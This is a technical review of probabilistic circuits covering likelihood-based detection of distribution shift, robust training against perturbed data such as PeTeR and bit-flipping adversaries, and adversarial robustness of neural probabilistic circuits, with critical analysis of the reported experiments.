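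They consider only discrete variables, so every entry lies between 0 and 1. Here are the averages for the four leaves and the root of the example circuit:

| Node | Circuit's own samples | Two fair coins | Source with X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 leaf, first product | 0.596 | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| X2 leaf, first product | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| X1 leaf, second product | 0.428 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| X2 leaf, second product | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
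| Root | 0.311 | 0.250 | 0.311 |
| Distance from own samples | 0 | 0.153 | 0.300 |

The average at the root misses the source with X2 = 1, but the leaves over X2 expose it.

Bhumika K and colleagues call HLD a pseudo-metric because two different distributions can have a distance of zero. For example, if the vector contained only leaves, the distance would depend only on the distributions of single variables. A source that produced X1 and X2 independently, with the right share of ones for each, would then be at distance zero from the example circuit. A positive distance, however, always means that the distributions differ. The distance is at most √m times the total variation distance, so dividing it by √m gives a lower bound on the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

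### Exact averages and a threshold

The test needs the average vector and its covariance matrix under the circuit's own distribution. For a node n with scope S, the average is

μ_n = Σ p(x_S) p_n(x_S),

where the sum runs over all values of the variables in S. One sums the other variables out of the full circuit, multiplies the result by the circuit below node n, and sums over everything that remains. For the root, this is the average likelihood computed earlier. A covariance requires the average of p_i(x) p_j(x), and so a product of three circuits.

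In a structured-decomposable circuit, any two scopes are identical, nested or disjoint, so the multiplication method from *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations* applies to all three factors.

Let Σ be this covariance matrix. If a batch of T inputs really comes from the circuit, its average vector deviates from μ_P with covariance Σ / T. The squared distance then has mean tr(Σ) / T and, for large T, variance 2 tr(Σ²) / T², where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Treating the squared distance as Gaussian gives the threshold

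τ = √[ tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) √(2 tr(Σ²)) ],

with z ≈ 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%. In the example circuit tr(Σ) is about 0.379 and tr(Σ²) about 0.084, so τ is about 1.03 / √T. For a batch of 100 the threshold is 0.103, below the distances of both shifted sources, but for a batch of 10 it rises to 0.32.

Computing all the covariances takes at most on the order of S²N³ steps, where N is the number of nodes in the circuit and S is the number of nodes selected. One circuit in the experiments has N = 405 and S = 297, so the worst case is about 6 × 10^12 steps. This computation runs only once, after training, and testing a batch then takes one ordinary pass per input. The exact calculation is infeasible for the random tensorized sum-product networks (RAT-SPNs) in the 2023 classification experiments, because they have over a million edges and are generally not structured-decomposable.

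The Gaussian approximation makes the threshold slightly too low because the true null distribution, that of a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables, is skewed to the right. If a single eigenvalue of Σ dominates, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 6.8% and a nominal 1% becomes 3.8%. The experiments show errors of about this size. On batches sampled from the trained circuits, HLD's false-alarm rate was 6 to 7% at the 5% level and about 3% at the 1% level, though the second figure assumes that two captions in the supplement are swapped, as they appear to be. Bhumika K and colleagues point out that one can compute the exact quantile numerically from the eigenvalues, which should correct the threshold for large batches.

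### More nodes can mean less power

HLD gives every node the same weight, however noisy its values are. In the example circuit, the leaf likelihoods vary much more than the root likelihood, so they can mask changes in it. With batches of 100 from two fair coins, HLD misses the shift about 10% of the time, while a test on the average root likelihood alone misses it less than 1% of the time.

The loss is larger when only the dependence between variables changes. For the source with independent X1 and X2 described above, HLD needs about 650 inputs for a 50% chance of detection, while the average root likelihood needs about 70. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation would reduce the problem, and the variances needed for this are already on the diagonal of the exact covariance matrix.

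In larger circuits, the distance depends mainly on leaves and on nodes that cover few variables, because nodes over many variables have minute likelihoods and contribute almost nothing. The trained circuits for Adult, one of the test datasets, have an average log-likelihood of about −13 nats, so a typical root likelihood is around two in a million. Leaf likelihoods are often above one half.

Using raw likelihoods instead of logarithms can also hide an extreme shift. Suppose a node assigns 1% of familiar inputs a likelihood of 0.5 and the rest a likelihood near zero, for an average of 0.005. If every input in a foreign batch of 100 gets zero likelihood, the averages differ by 0.005, which is below the 5% threshold of about 0.009 for this node alone. The same batch could be unmistakable on a logarithmic scale.

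### The experiments

Bhumika K and colleagues tested HLD on five tabular datasets and on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. Adult and Census-KDD contain personal data grouped by income, Connect-4 contains board-game positions grouped by outcome, Covertype describes plots of forest land, and Sensorless contains measurements from healthy and faulty motors. In each trial, one class served as the familiar data and another as the shifted data, for instance won Connect-4 positions against lost ones.

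The tabular data contain 21 such pairs of classes, ten of them from Sensorless, and there are 90 pairs of digits. For each pair, a hidden Chow-Liu tree (HCLT) with four hidden states was trained on half of the familiar class. Each batch size was then tested in 500 trials, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

They compared HLD with four other methods:

- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how similar inputs are within each of two samples, and how similar they are between the samples.
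- Root likelihood compares the average log-likelihood of the batch with that of a reference sample.
- Typicality compares the same average with an estimate of the circuit's entropy.
- Tractable dropout inference (TDI) compares average dropout uncertainty between the batch and a reference sample.

The table shows average results for the tabular data. The false positives come from real held-out data of the familiar class.

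| Method | Power, 1 input | Power, 10 inputs | Power, 100 inputs | Power, 1,000 inputs | False positives, 10 inputs | False positives, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLD | 0.040 | 0.716 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.065 | 0.178 |
| MMD | 0.028 | 0.681 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.807 |
| Root likelihood | 0.090 | 0.276 | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.054 | 0.446 |
| Typicality | 0.119 | 0.352 | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.048 | 0.753 |
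| TDI | 0.089 | 0.275 | 0.544 | 0.785 | 0.055 | 0.428 |

At a batch size of 10, the false-positive rates are similar, so the tests' power can be compared fairly. HLD and MMD detect more than twice as many shifts as the scores based on root likelihood or dropout. On MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, all the methods do well with ten images: HLD reaches 0.997, MMD 0.962, typicality 0.944, TDI 0.906 and root likelihood 0.905.

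When HLD tests tabular inputs one at a time, it flags 4.0% of shifted inputs and 3.7% of familiar ones, which is no better than guessing. On single 7-by-7 digits, typicality has the highest power at 0.624, followed by TDI at 0.500, root likelihood at 0.498 and HLD at 0.419. HLD's threshold also relies on the central limit theorem, which doesn't apply to a batch of one. Its false-positive rate on single samples from the circuit ranges from 0.9% on Census-KDD to 14.9% on full-size MNIST.

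The design also favours HLD because HLD uses exact averages, while most of the other tests have to estimate them from a reference sample no larger than the batch, even though a circuit can generate thousands of samples with little compute. Estimating the averages this way roughly doubles the variance of a difference between two averages. For single inputs, the reference is a single sample. If log-likelihoods are Gaussian and a shift moves their average by two standard deviations, a 5% test detects about 29% of shifted inputs with one reference sample, compared with about 52% with an unlimited reference.

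With larger reference samples, MMD could match HLD, which has only a small lead. Root likelihood and TDI would still trail on the tabular data, because the power of both is only about 0.62 even with batches of 200.

Likelihood alone can fail to detect a shift, as Connect-4 shows. With batches of 1,000 positions, the root likelihood test flags 34% of shifted batches but 76% of familiar ones. The results vary widely between pairs, which implies that the test nearly always detects one of the three shifts and hardly ever detects the other two. In those two cases, the circuit gives the shifted positions about the same average log-likelihood as its own samples, while the average for real positions from the familiar class is further from that of the samples. Most earlier likelihood experiments with circuits used easier pairs of datasets, which could not reveal this weakness. HLD and MMD detect all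 three Connect-4 shifts with batches of 500.

HLD can also indicate which variables have shifted, since each node's contribution to the distance belongs to a known set of variables. When Bhumika K and colleagues compared a circuit for the digit 0 with a batch of 8s, the largest contributions came from the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 doesn't. They give only a few examples and don't measure how often the indicated region is right.

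### TDI retested

This experiment compares TDI with plain likelihood, a comparison that was missing in 2023. On circuits trained to fit the data, the two scores hardly differ in power. Their average powers differ by at most 0.011 at any batch size on the tabular data, and by at most 0.002 on 7-by-7 MNIST. The exception is full-size MNIST, where root likelihood reaches 0.921 for batches of ten images and TDI only 0.850, though TDI is slightly ahead for batches of 50.

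The dropout formulas may explain why the results are so close. These circuits have no classes, so TDI has to build its score from the mean or variance of the likelihood instead of the entropy of class probabilities. Dropout multiplies the mean likelihood of every input by the same factor. The logarithm of the standard deviation equals the logarithm of the mean plus half the logarithm of the relative variance. Since likelihoods can differ by many orders of magnitude between inputs, the mean usually dominates this sum. A TDI score that doesn't divide by the mean will therefore largely repeat the likelihood. This explanation is a guess, because Bhumika K and colleagues state neither the exact score nor the dropout rate.

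This may be only weak evidence against TDI, which Ventola and colleagues developed to measure a classifier's uncertainty about labels. Bhumika K and colleagues adapted it to unlabelled batches, averaged its scores, and gave it the same small reference samples as the other baselines. They were also proposing a rival method. Their experiment doesn't use class probabilities, so it doesn't contradict the finding that TDI produced higher entropies on unfamiliar photographs.

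It does cast doubt on the narrower claim that dropout adds useful information to the likelihood of a circuit trained as a density model. The two scores also match on single inputs (0.089 and 0.090 on the tabular data), so batching doesn't explain the result. Root likelihood was subject to the same restrictions, so a bias towards HLD can't easily explain why TDI fails to beat it.

### Which nodes do the work?

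Bhumika K and colleagues built their vector from leaves and sum nodes after comparing several combinations. With batches of ten, this combination had an average power of 0.369 on the tabular data, and adding product nodes lowered it to 0.177. But in the main results, HLD had a power of 0.716 at the same batch size, with what should be the same vector. Neither the paper nor the supplement explains the difference.

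The figure of 0.369 is the plain average of five tables in the supplement, one for each dataset. Four of the datasets also have their own table of main results, which allows a direct comparison for batches of ten:

| Dataset | HLD, main results | HLD, node comparison | Leaves only, node comparison | TDI, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census-KDD | 0.968 | 0.441 | 0.453 | 0.501 |
| Connect-4 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.020 |
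| Covertype | 0.491 | 0.237 | 0.459 | 0.070 |
| Sensorless | 0.978 | 0.122 | 0.968 | 0.405 |

There is no table of main results for the Adult dataset at the 5% level. Power on Adult is 0.968 in the node comparison but 0.104 in a separate test of circuit size with the same batch size and number of hidden states.

Different preprocessing may explain part of this discrepancy. An HCLT with four hidden states has four leaves per variable, so the Covertype circuit in the node comparison, with 40 leaves, should have 10 variables, while the dataset description lists 54. But the Sensorless circuit has the expected 192 leaves for 48 variables, and Sensorless shows the largest discrepancy.

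On three of the four datasets, the main results are close to those for leaves alone, perhaps because some of the main runs used only leaves. That would not explain the Census-KDD results, and the match on Connect-4 is looser at larger batch sizes.

The discrepancy affects the ranking of methods. If the lower figures are right, HLD falls behind TDI on Census-KDD and Sensorless at this batch size. On Sensorless it would still be behind with batches of 100, at 0.637 against 0.825.

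The node comparison also weakens the case for a hierarchy. Averaged over the five datasets, leaves alone have a power of 0.577 for batches of ten, compared with 0.369 for leaves and sum nodes together. Their power is also higher for batches of 50 (0.935 against 0.844) and 100 (0.979 against 0.918). A test on leaves alone compares the distributions of single variables, which doesn't require a deep circuit. The summary in the main text lists only combinations of node types, so this result appears only in the supplement.

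On Sensorless, sum nodes alone flag virtually none of the shifted batches of 50 or 100, fewer than a detector that flagged 5% of batches at random. This could happen if raw likelihoods are already close to zero for familiar inputs, as in the calculation above.

Some other averages are also inconsistent. HLD's false-positive rates for batches of 1,000 are 0.225, 0.253, 0.077 and 0.351 on the four datasets with their own tables. Even if HLD raised no false alarms on Adult, the average over five datasets would be 0.181, slightly above the reported 0.178. MMD's false-positive rate is 0.807 at the 5% level in the main results, but lower, at 0.661, at the more permissive 10% level in the supplement. The reported standard deviation of HLD's power at a batch size of ten is 0.07, but powers between 0.117 and 0.978 imply a value closer to 0.4, so the claim that HLD is more consistent across datasets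 at small batch sizes lacks support.

### False alarms from a misfitted circuit

HLD tests whether a batch comes from the circuit's distribution. No trained circuit fits perfectly, so real familiar data come from a slightly different distribution. As the batch size T grows, the gap between the two distributions stays the same, but the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The test will therefore flag a large enough batch of familiar data almost every time.

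Even a small error in the circuit can cause false alarms on familiar data. Suppose the example circuit gives its first product a weight of 0.60, but the true weight is 0.65. The distance between the circuit and the real data is then about 0.04. A familiar batch of 420 inputs triggers an alarm about half the time, and a familiar batch of 4,000 nearly always does.

On 7-by-7 MNIST, HLD's false-positive rate on real familiar digits rises from 7.8% for batches of 10 to 17.8% for batches of 1,000. The full 28-by-28 images are much harder to model, and samples from those circuits look fragmented and noisy. On these images, the rate rises from 6.6% to 82.3% over the same batch sizes. All the other methods have higher rates at 1,000 images: 85.8% for TDI, 88.8% for root likelihood, 92.1% for typicality and 99.5% for MMD. Because HLD also flags most familiar batches of this size, its perfect power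 here is little evidence that it can tell unfamiliar data from familiar data.

Even at a lower significance level, HLD flags too many familiar batches once the batches are large enough. For batches of 2,500 on the tabular data, it flags 62% of familiar batches at the 10% level and 39% at the 1% level, assuming again that the captions are swapped, as they appear to be. Smaller batches reduce false positives more. On full-size MNIST, HLD already has a power of 1.00 with 50 images, at a false-positive rate of 10.1%, so a user with 1,000 images would do better to test only 50 of them.

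Adding hidden states may not solve the problem. On Adult, increasing their number from 4 to 16 improved the average log-likelihood only from −13.50 to −13.08 nats, and Bhumika K and colleagues don't report whether this reduced false alarms. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (Pote and Meel, 2021) presents a test of whether two circuits represent similar distributions, but it can't measure misfit here because the true distribution isn't available as a circuit.

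Held-out data would address the problem directly. Bhumika K and colleagues assume that the trained circuit is the only record of the familiar data at deployment, and they present the absence of a calibration sample as an advantage. But whoever trains the circuit could set aside some of the data, compute the average vector and covariance matrix from it, and store these with the circuit in place of the exact values. For Sensorless, the average vector has only 297 entries.

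The test would then compare a new batch with the held-out data, so misfit alone would no longer cause false alarms. The threshold would have to allow for sampling error in the stored averages. For Sensorless, which has 2,660 held-out examples available, this would raise the threshold for a batch of 1,000 by about 17%. Bhumika K and colleagues set aside half of each familiar class but used it only to count false alarms.

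## Worst-case studies: training circuits to withstand perturbed data

Detection methods look for inputs that don't fit a circuit. Other research changes the circuit so that slightly altered data still get a reasonable likelihood. This helps anyone who needs the likelihood itself, for example to compress data that contain a few recording errors. It can also make altered inputs harder to detect, because a likelihood detector relies on their having low likelihoods.

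### Learning against the worst nearby distribution

Bertsimas and Nohadani (2019), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, distinguish between random data errors, which follow some distribution, and adversarial ones, which do the most harm possible within given limits. Distributionally robust learning takes the adversarial view of a whole dataset. It solves

max over P of min over Q of E_Q[log P(X)], subject to W(P̂, Q) ≤ ε.

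Here P̂ is the distribution of the training data, P is the model, and Q is the distribution that an imaginary adversary substitutes for the data. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P̂ into Q. For yes/no variables, a natural measure of distance is the number of values that change, so ε is the average number of flipped values per input.

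Suppose a single variable is 1 in 90% of the training data, and ε = 0.1. The adversary can change 10% of all inputs from 1 to 0, which leaves 80% of them at 1. Ordinary maximum likelihood sets the probability of a 1 to 0.9, while the robust solution sets it to 0.8. The robust solution lowers the average log-likelihood on clean data from −0.325 to −0.362 nats, but raises it in the worst case from −0.545 to −0.500.

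If P can be any distribution, the robust solution under logarithmic loss is the distribution with the highest entropy that the adversary can reach within the allowed distance. In the example circuit, an average of 0.22 flips per input is enough to turn the circuit's distribution into two fair coins, so with ε = 0.22 the best robust model gives all four inputs a probability of 0.25. No alteration can lower this model's likelihood, but the model has lost everything the circuit had learned.

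*Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) limits the adversary with the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance, for models from the exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares probabilities input by input and ignores how similar the inputs are. The Wasserstein distance suits recording errors and small attacks better because it treats an input with one flipped value as close to the original, even if the changed input never occurred in training.

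### Softened data and higher entropy

A gentler approach is to train on random errors instead of worst-case ones. *Tractable Regularization of Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu and Van den Broeck, 2021) does this with data softening, which treats each recorded yes/no value as correct with probability β and flipped with probability 1 − β. Each training example then represents every possible input, with more weight on inputs similar to the example.

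A circuit can account for all these inputs exactly without listing them, which would be impossible. A leaf that checks whether a variable is 1 normally outputs 1 or 0. With softened data it outputs β or 1 − β, and the rest of the computation stays the same. In a deterministic circuit (at most one non-zero child per sum node), this method finds the best weights in time proportional to circuit size times the number of examples. Other circuits need several training steps, each taking that much time. By contrast, Liu and Van den Broeck prove that even computing the likelihood of softened data is #P-hard for a single artificial neuron.

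With β = 0.998, the value used for the main results, a variable that is 1 in every training example still gets a probability of about 0.002 for 0. An unexpected 0 lowers the log-likelihood by about 6.2 nats instead of giving the whole input zero probability. The average number of flips is only 0.032 for an input with 16 variables and 2 for one with 1,000.

Liu and Van den Broeck also add τ times the circuit's entropy to the average log-likelihood that training maximises. On a protein dataset, a model that memorised the examples would have an entropy of 3, a badly overfitted model had 92, and one that generalised well had 177. Computing the entropy exactly is coNP-hard for circuits that aren't deterministic, so the method uses the joint entropy of the observed and hidden variables. Entropy also determines the solution in robust learning, where the limit on distance replaces τ.

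They used both techniques to train hidden Chow-Liu trees (HCLTs) on 20 standard datasets. Compared with two methods for learning deterministic circuits and four for sum-product networks, the trees had the highest test likelihood on 10 datasets. On DNA, their average log-likelihood was −79.05 nats, compared with −81.21 for the best sum-product network. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of regularisation from that of the HCLT structure. In separate tests on fixed deterministic structures, however, both techniques usually did better than Laplace smoothing, which adds a small count to every edge. All the test data were clean, so these results show less overfitting but don't measure robustness to altered inputs.

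### An adversary that flips bits

In *Robust learning of tractable probabilistic models*, Peddi, Rahman and Gogate (2022) train circuits on harmful errors instead of random ones. They take the circuit's structure and a complete training set as given, and learn the parameters through a game between an adversary and a learner. The adversary flips a limited number of bits in each training example to lower its likelihood, and the learner adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood of the altered examples. The learner searches locally using gradients, so it may not find the best parameters.

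This adversary is weaker than one limited only by the Wasserstein distance. With a budget of one flip, it can change at most one bit in each example, whereas a Wasserstein adversary with the same budget could flip four bits in a quarter of the examples and none in the rest. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also distinguishes pointwise from distributional attacks, and extends a training method for neural networks from pointwise attacks to distributional ones.

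The clearest results for this method come from Ciotinga and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own, PeTeR. On NLTCS, a survey of older people with 16 yes/no variables, they attacked an ordinary circuit by flipping five variables in each input. This lowered its average log-likelihood to −23.02 nats, while the circuit trained with the bit-flipping adversary averaged −10.61 on the same inputs. But on clean data that circuit averaged −10.86, compared with −6.09 for the ordinary one.

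In *Learning Distributionally Robust Tractable Probabilistic Models in Continuous Domains*, Dong, Amato and colleagues (2024) show that robust learning on continuous data is efficient for any model that can compute exact log-likelihoods and learn efficiently from weighted examples. They report much higher likelihoods on adversarial test sets, and sometimes higher ones on clean data. Ciotinga and colleagues describe the 2022 paper as, to their knowledge, the only previous work on Wasserstein robustness for tractable models, but they seem to have overlooked the closely related work by Dong, Amato and colleagues.

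### PeTeR: making a trained circuit robust without data

PeTeR starts from a trained circuit P̂ and needs no training data. Its objective is

max over P of min over Q of E_Q[log P(X)], subject to CW(P̂, Q) ≤ ε.

P and Q are circuits with the same structure as P̂ and differ from it only in their parameters. The adversary can therefore choose only distributions close to the trained circuit, which may itself differ from the real data.

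CW is the Circuit-Wasserstein distance, which Ciotinga and Choi introduced in 2025. The true Wasserstein distance is #P-hard to compute, even between distributions whose variables are independent. For structured-decomposable circuits, CW replaces it with a calculation that works upwards from the leaves:

- Two leaves: the ordinary Wasserstein distance between their distributions. For yes/no leaves with probabilities a and b, this is |a − b|.
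- Two product nodes: the sum of the distances between corresponding children.
- Two sum nodes: the lowest cost of matching the weights of one node's children to the weights of the other's, where matching two children costs the distance between them.

This procedure finds one valid way of moving the probability mass, so the true distance can't be larger than CW. It may be smaller, because a plan that ignores the circuit's structure can move the mass a shorter total distance. In the example circuit, the true distance to two fair coins is 0.22, but any circuit of the same shape that represents two fair coins is at a CW of at least 0.38. One circuit that reaches this minimum keeps the root weights and changes the first product's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.5, and the second's from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.5, giving a CW of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

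An upper bound keeps the adversary within the Wasserstein limit, but it also rules out some distributions that the limit would allow. With ε = 0.22, a Wasserstein adversary could turn the example circuit into two fair coins, but PeTeR's adversary could not. Robustness within the CW limit therefore doesn't guarantee robustness within the same Wasserstein limit.

To solve the problem, Ciotinga and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, λ × (CW(P̂, Q) − ε). They prove that the optimal solution stays the same. Training starts with P and Q both equal to P̂, and then repeats three kinds of update:

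- Draw samples from Q and adjust P to raise their average log-likelihood.
- Adjust Q to lower the likelihood under P without moving too far from P̂.
- Raise λ if Q has exceeded the distance limit, and lower it, though never below zero, if Q is within the limit.

Training updates Q and λ several times for each update to P. These updates need the gradient of CW, which involves a small linear program at each pair of sum nodes. The gradient comes from the program's dual variables, which measure how its optimal value changes with each child's weight. The dual variables can jump, but Ciotinga and colleagues report stable training. They suggest that the jumps even out because each sum node is paired with several in the other circuit.

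Computing E_Q[log P(X)] exactly is #P-hard unless the circuits are deterministic, and HCLTs are not. The update to P therefore uses samples from Q, which add noise but no systematic error. The update to Q relies on Jensen's inequality,

E_Q[log P(X)] ≤ log E_Q[P(X)],

and minimises the right-hand side. This quantity is the logarithm of an average likelihood, which compatible circuits can compute exactly by multiplication.

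The substitution weakens the adversary, because an average likelihood barely changes when the worst inputs become even less likely. Suppose Q puts 90% of its probability on an input with likelihood 0.5 and moves the remaining 10% to a much less likely input. The true objective is −1.08 nats if that input has likelihood 0.01, and −2.01 if it has likelihood 0.000001. The substitute is −0.80 in both cases, so PeTeR's adversary gains almost nothing by choosing the more damaging input.

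Ciotinga and colleagues say their framework guarantees strong performance for every distribution within the CW distance limit. An exact solution would give the best possible worst-case value within that limit. The practical algorithm uses gradient steps and a weaker adversary, so it provides no such guarantee for the circuit it returns, and its benefit has to be measured.

### Tests on seven binary datasets

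Ciotinga and colleagues trained HCLTs on seven datasets with between 16 and about 1,000 variables. They compared ordinary training, training against Peddi and colleagues' bit-flipping adversary, and PeTeR, with budgets of one, three and five flips. They tested each method on the original test set, an adversarial version and ten random versions. They created the adversarial version by greedily altering each input to lower its likelihood under the ordinarily trained circuit as far as possible.

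These are the average log-likelihoods on NLTCS, in nats, with higher values being better:

| Flips | Training | Clean | Adversarial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | −6.09 | −11.26 | −8.41 |
| 1 | Bit-flipping adversary | −9.36 | −10.91 | −10.13 |
| 1 | PeTeR | −6.79 | −9.31 | −8.04 |
| 5 | Ordinary | −6.09 | −23.02 | −13.24 |
| 5 | Bit-flipping adversary | −10.86 | −10.61 | −11.44 |
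| 5 | PeTeR | −9.90 | −11.75 | −10.76 |

With one flip, PeTeR does 0.70 nats worse than the ordinary circuit on clean data, but 1.95 nats better on adversarial data and 0.37 nats better on randomly altered data. On a mix of clean and altered inputs, its average is higher only if more than about 26% of the inputs are adversarial, or more than about 65% have a random flip. Someone who expects occasional recording errors would therefore do better with the ordinary circuit, at least by this measure.

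The results look less impressive with five flips. A circuit that gave every possible input the same probability would score −16 log 2, or −11.09, on all three test sets, which is better than PeTeR's −11.75 on adversarial data. On clean data, PeTeR is only 1.19 nats better than this uniform circuit, while ordinary training is 5.00 nats better. On MSNBC, a record of website visits with 17 variables, the uniform circuit scores −11.78. This is slightly better than both robust methods under five adversarial flips, where training against the bit-flipping adversary scores −11.85 and PeTeR scores −11.95. Five changes are a lot for an input with 16 or 17 values, so little of the original signal may remain.

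Ciotinga and colleagues write that PeTeR beats the bit-flipping method on most of the adversarial datasets. Their results table doesn't support this if one counts each combination of dataset and budget separately. Here is the number of datasets, out of seven, on which PeTeR has the higher likelihood:

| Flips | Clean | Adversarial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
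| Total out of 21 | 19 | 10 | 19 |

PeTeR wins 10 of the 21 adversarial comparisons, six of them with a single flip. The statement would be correct if one win at any budget counted as a win for the whole dataset. PeTeR clearly leads on clean and randomly altered data, which is notable for a method that uses no training examples.

Ciotinga and colleagues attribute the losses at larger budgets to the gap between CW and the true distance, which keeps PeTeR's adversary from reaching some of the more harmful distributions. The substitute objective could also cause these losses. They don't report an experiment that would separate the two causes, such as one on deterministic circuits, which don't need the substitute objective.

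Under random flips, ordinary training performs best of the three methods in 6 of 21 cases: at all three budgets on Netflix, at one and three flips on BBC, and at one flip on Movie. The differences on BBC are smaller than the variation between random test sets. Training for the worst case can thus slightly reduce performance under random flips.

Several features of the experiments limit these conclusions. The attack targets the ordinary circuit, so the robust circuits are never tested on their own worst-case inputs. This probably inflates their adversarial scores relative to the ordinary circuit's. The reported error margins cover variation across random alterations of the test set, but not across repeated training runs. Training also seems not to have found a good solution in every case. For example, the bit-flipping method fits clean MSNBC data better with a budget of three flips than with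 one (−8.47 against −9.14), although a smaller budget should allow a closer fit.

The comparison also omits data softening, although training with β = 15/16 would be the natural way to prepare a circuit for one random flip among 16 values. On six of the seven datasets, the regularised HCLTs of Liu and Van den Broeck have higher clean likelihoods than the ordinary HCLTs used here, for example −50.81 against −52.81 on Movie. The circuits may differ in size and training, but the ordinary baseline was evidently not the strongest available.

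### Attacks on a network in front of a circuit

For neural probabilistic circuits, robustness means keeping the right label when someone alters an image. In these models, a neural network estimates attributes of the image, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign, and a circuit represents how attributes and classes occur together. With attributes a = (a_1, …, a_K), the class probability is

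p(y | x) = Σ p(a_1 | x) × … × p(a_K | x) × p(y | a),

where the sum runs over all combinations of attributes.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that an attack on the image can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities, measured by total variation distance. They conclude that adding the circuit doesn't reduce robustness. But the proof doesn't require a circuit, because averaging over attributes with any fixed table of p(y | a) can't increase this distance. The result also doesn't limit the damage if the attack completely changes the attributes.

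To correct some of these changes, Chen and Zhao propose a robust version, RNPC, which works like an error-correcting code. Suppose the usual attributes of a no-entry sign are red, circle and slash, and an attack makes the network see blue instead of red. If no sign in the dataset is a blue circle with a slash, the nearest familiar combination still belongs to the no-entry sign. RNPC therefore adds up the probability of all combinations within r changes of a class's usual ones, and counts the total towards that class. If the usual combinations of different classes differ in at least d attributes, the radius is

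r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋,

the number of errors that a code with minimum distance d can always correct.

In the MNIST-Add5 experiment, each image shows five handwritten digits, which the model has to recognise as attributes, and the class is their sum. Chen and Zhao restricted the data so that d = 5, which gives r = 2. On clean images, accuracy was 99.40% for the ordinary version and 99.51% for RNPC. Chen and Zhao then attacked one digit at a time with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the network's error while keeping each change below a limit. At a limit of 0.11 per pixel value, accuracy fell below 40% for the ordinary version but stayed above 80% for RNPC.

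This large gain depends on an unusually favourable dataset. With five digits and d = 5, at most ten of the 46 possible sums can occur. RNPC's lead tends to shrink once an attack targets more attributes than the radius covers. On synthetic faces the two versions performed almost equally well, and on a selection of traffic signs RNPC had no clear advantage. An attack on one attribute of a sign also disrupted the others, because the network had learned to use features that occur together, such as a diamond shape and the colour white. Training the network on attacked images reduced this problem and made both versions more robust. In the full traffic-sign dataset, some classes differ in only one attribute, so the radius is zero and RNPC can't correct any errors.

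The attacks also target RNPC's attribute predictions rather than its final label. An attacker who knows how RNPC combines the attributes could target the label directly and might do more damage.

Chen and Zhao also varied the radius on MNIST-Add5. At r = 5, every combination of digits counts equally towards every class, so the image no longer affects the prediction. Accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. This model is perfectly robust, but like the circuit with equal probabilities for all inputs, it has no practical use.

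In another defence, a person corrects some of the attributes. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use a circuit based on a causal graph to update the remaining attributes after each correction. They combine the neural network's estimate, weighted by 1 − α, with the circuit's, weighted by α. Under an attack on all attributes, this model's accuracy was relatively low at first but was the highest of the tested models once a person had corrected at least one attribute. The best α was between 0.7 and 0.9 under attack, compared with 0.3 on clean data. Relying more on the circuit makes sense under attack because the network is less reliable. But α = 0.3 would then be a poor choice, and a user who can't tell whether an attack is happening doesn't know which value to use.

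### Robust likelihoods and detection

Robust training raises the likelihood of altered inputs, but a likelihood detector identifies such inputs by their low likelihood. With the example circuit, using low likelihood to detect fair coin flips gives an AUROC of 0.63. The robust model for ε = 0.22 gives every input the same likelihood, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

The NLTCS results show the same tendency. The table gives the average log-likelihood of clean inputs minus that of adversarial ones, in nats:

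| Flips | Ordinary training | Bit-flipping adversary | PeTeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.17 | 1.55 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 12.34 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 16.93 | −0.25 | 1.85 |

PeTeR has a smaller gap than ordinary training on all seven datasets and at all three budgets. With the bit-flipping adversary and five flips, the gap on NLTCS is slightly negative, so altered inputs receive a higher average likelihood than clean ones. This is understandable because that circuit was fitted to altered examples. A test that flags batches with a low average likelihood would miss this attack at any batch size.

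A smaller gap doesn't always mean worse detection, since detection also depends on how much individual likelihoods vary. If robust training halves both the gap and the spread, a detector works as well as before. Ciotinga and colleagues report only averages, which aren't enough to calculate an AUROC.

Robust training could also cause more false alarms in batch tests that compare new data with the circuit's own distribution. With a budget of one flip, PeTeR's average log-likelihood on clean NLTCS data is 0.70 nats lower than the ordinary circuit's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real data to the circuit is therefore 0.70 nats larger, which makes these tests more likely to flag a large batch of familiar data as shifted.

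The conflict arises only if one likelihood has to serve both purposes. Since PeTeR starts from an ordinary trained circuit, a user can keep that circuit for detection and use the robust one for everything else. PeTeR also produces a third circuit, the adversary's distribution Q. The ratio Q(x) / P̂(x) indicates whether an input looks more like altered data or familiar data, and each likelihood takes one pass to compute. Q would provide the model of foreign data that a likelihood detector normally lacks, but it would help only against alterations similar to those in Q.

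Neural probabilistic circuits could separate the two tasks in a similar way. RNPC can label a blue circle with a slash as a no-entry sign even though its circuit assigns that combination of attributes a very low probability, which could trigger a warning. Chen and Zhao measure only whether the label is correct.

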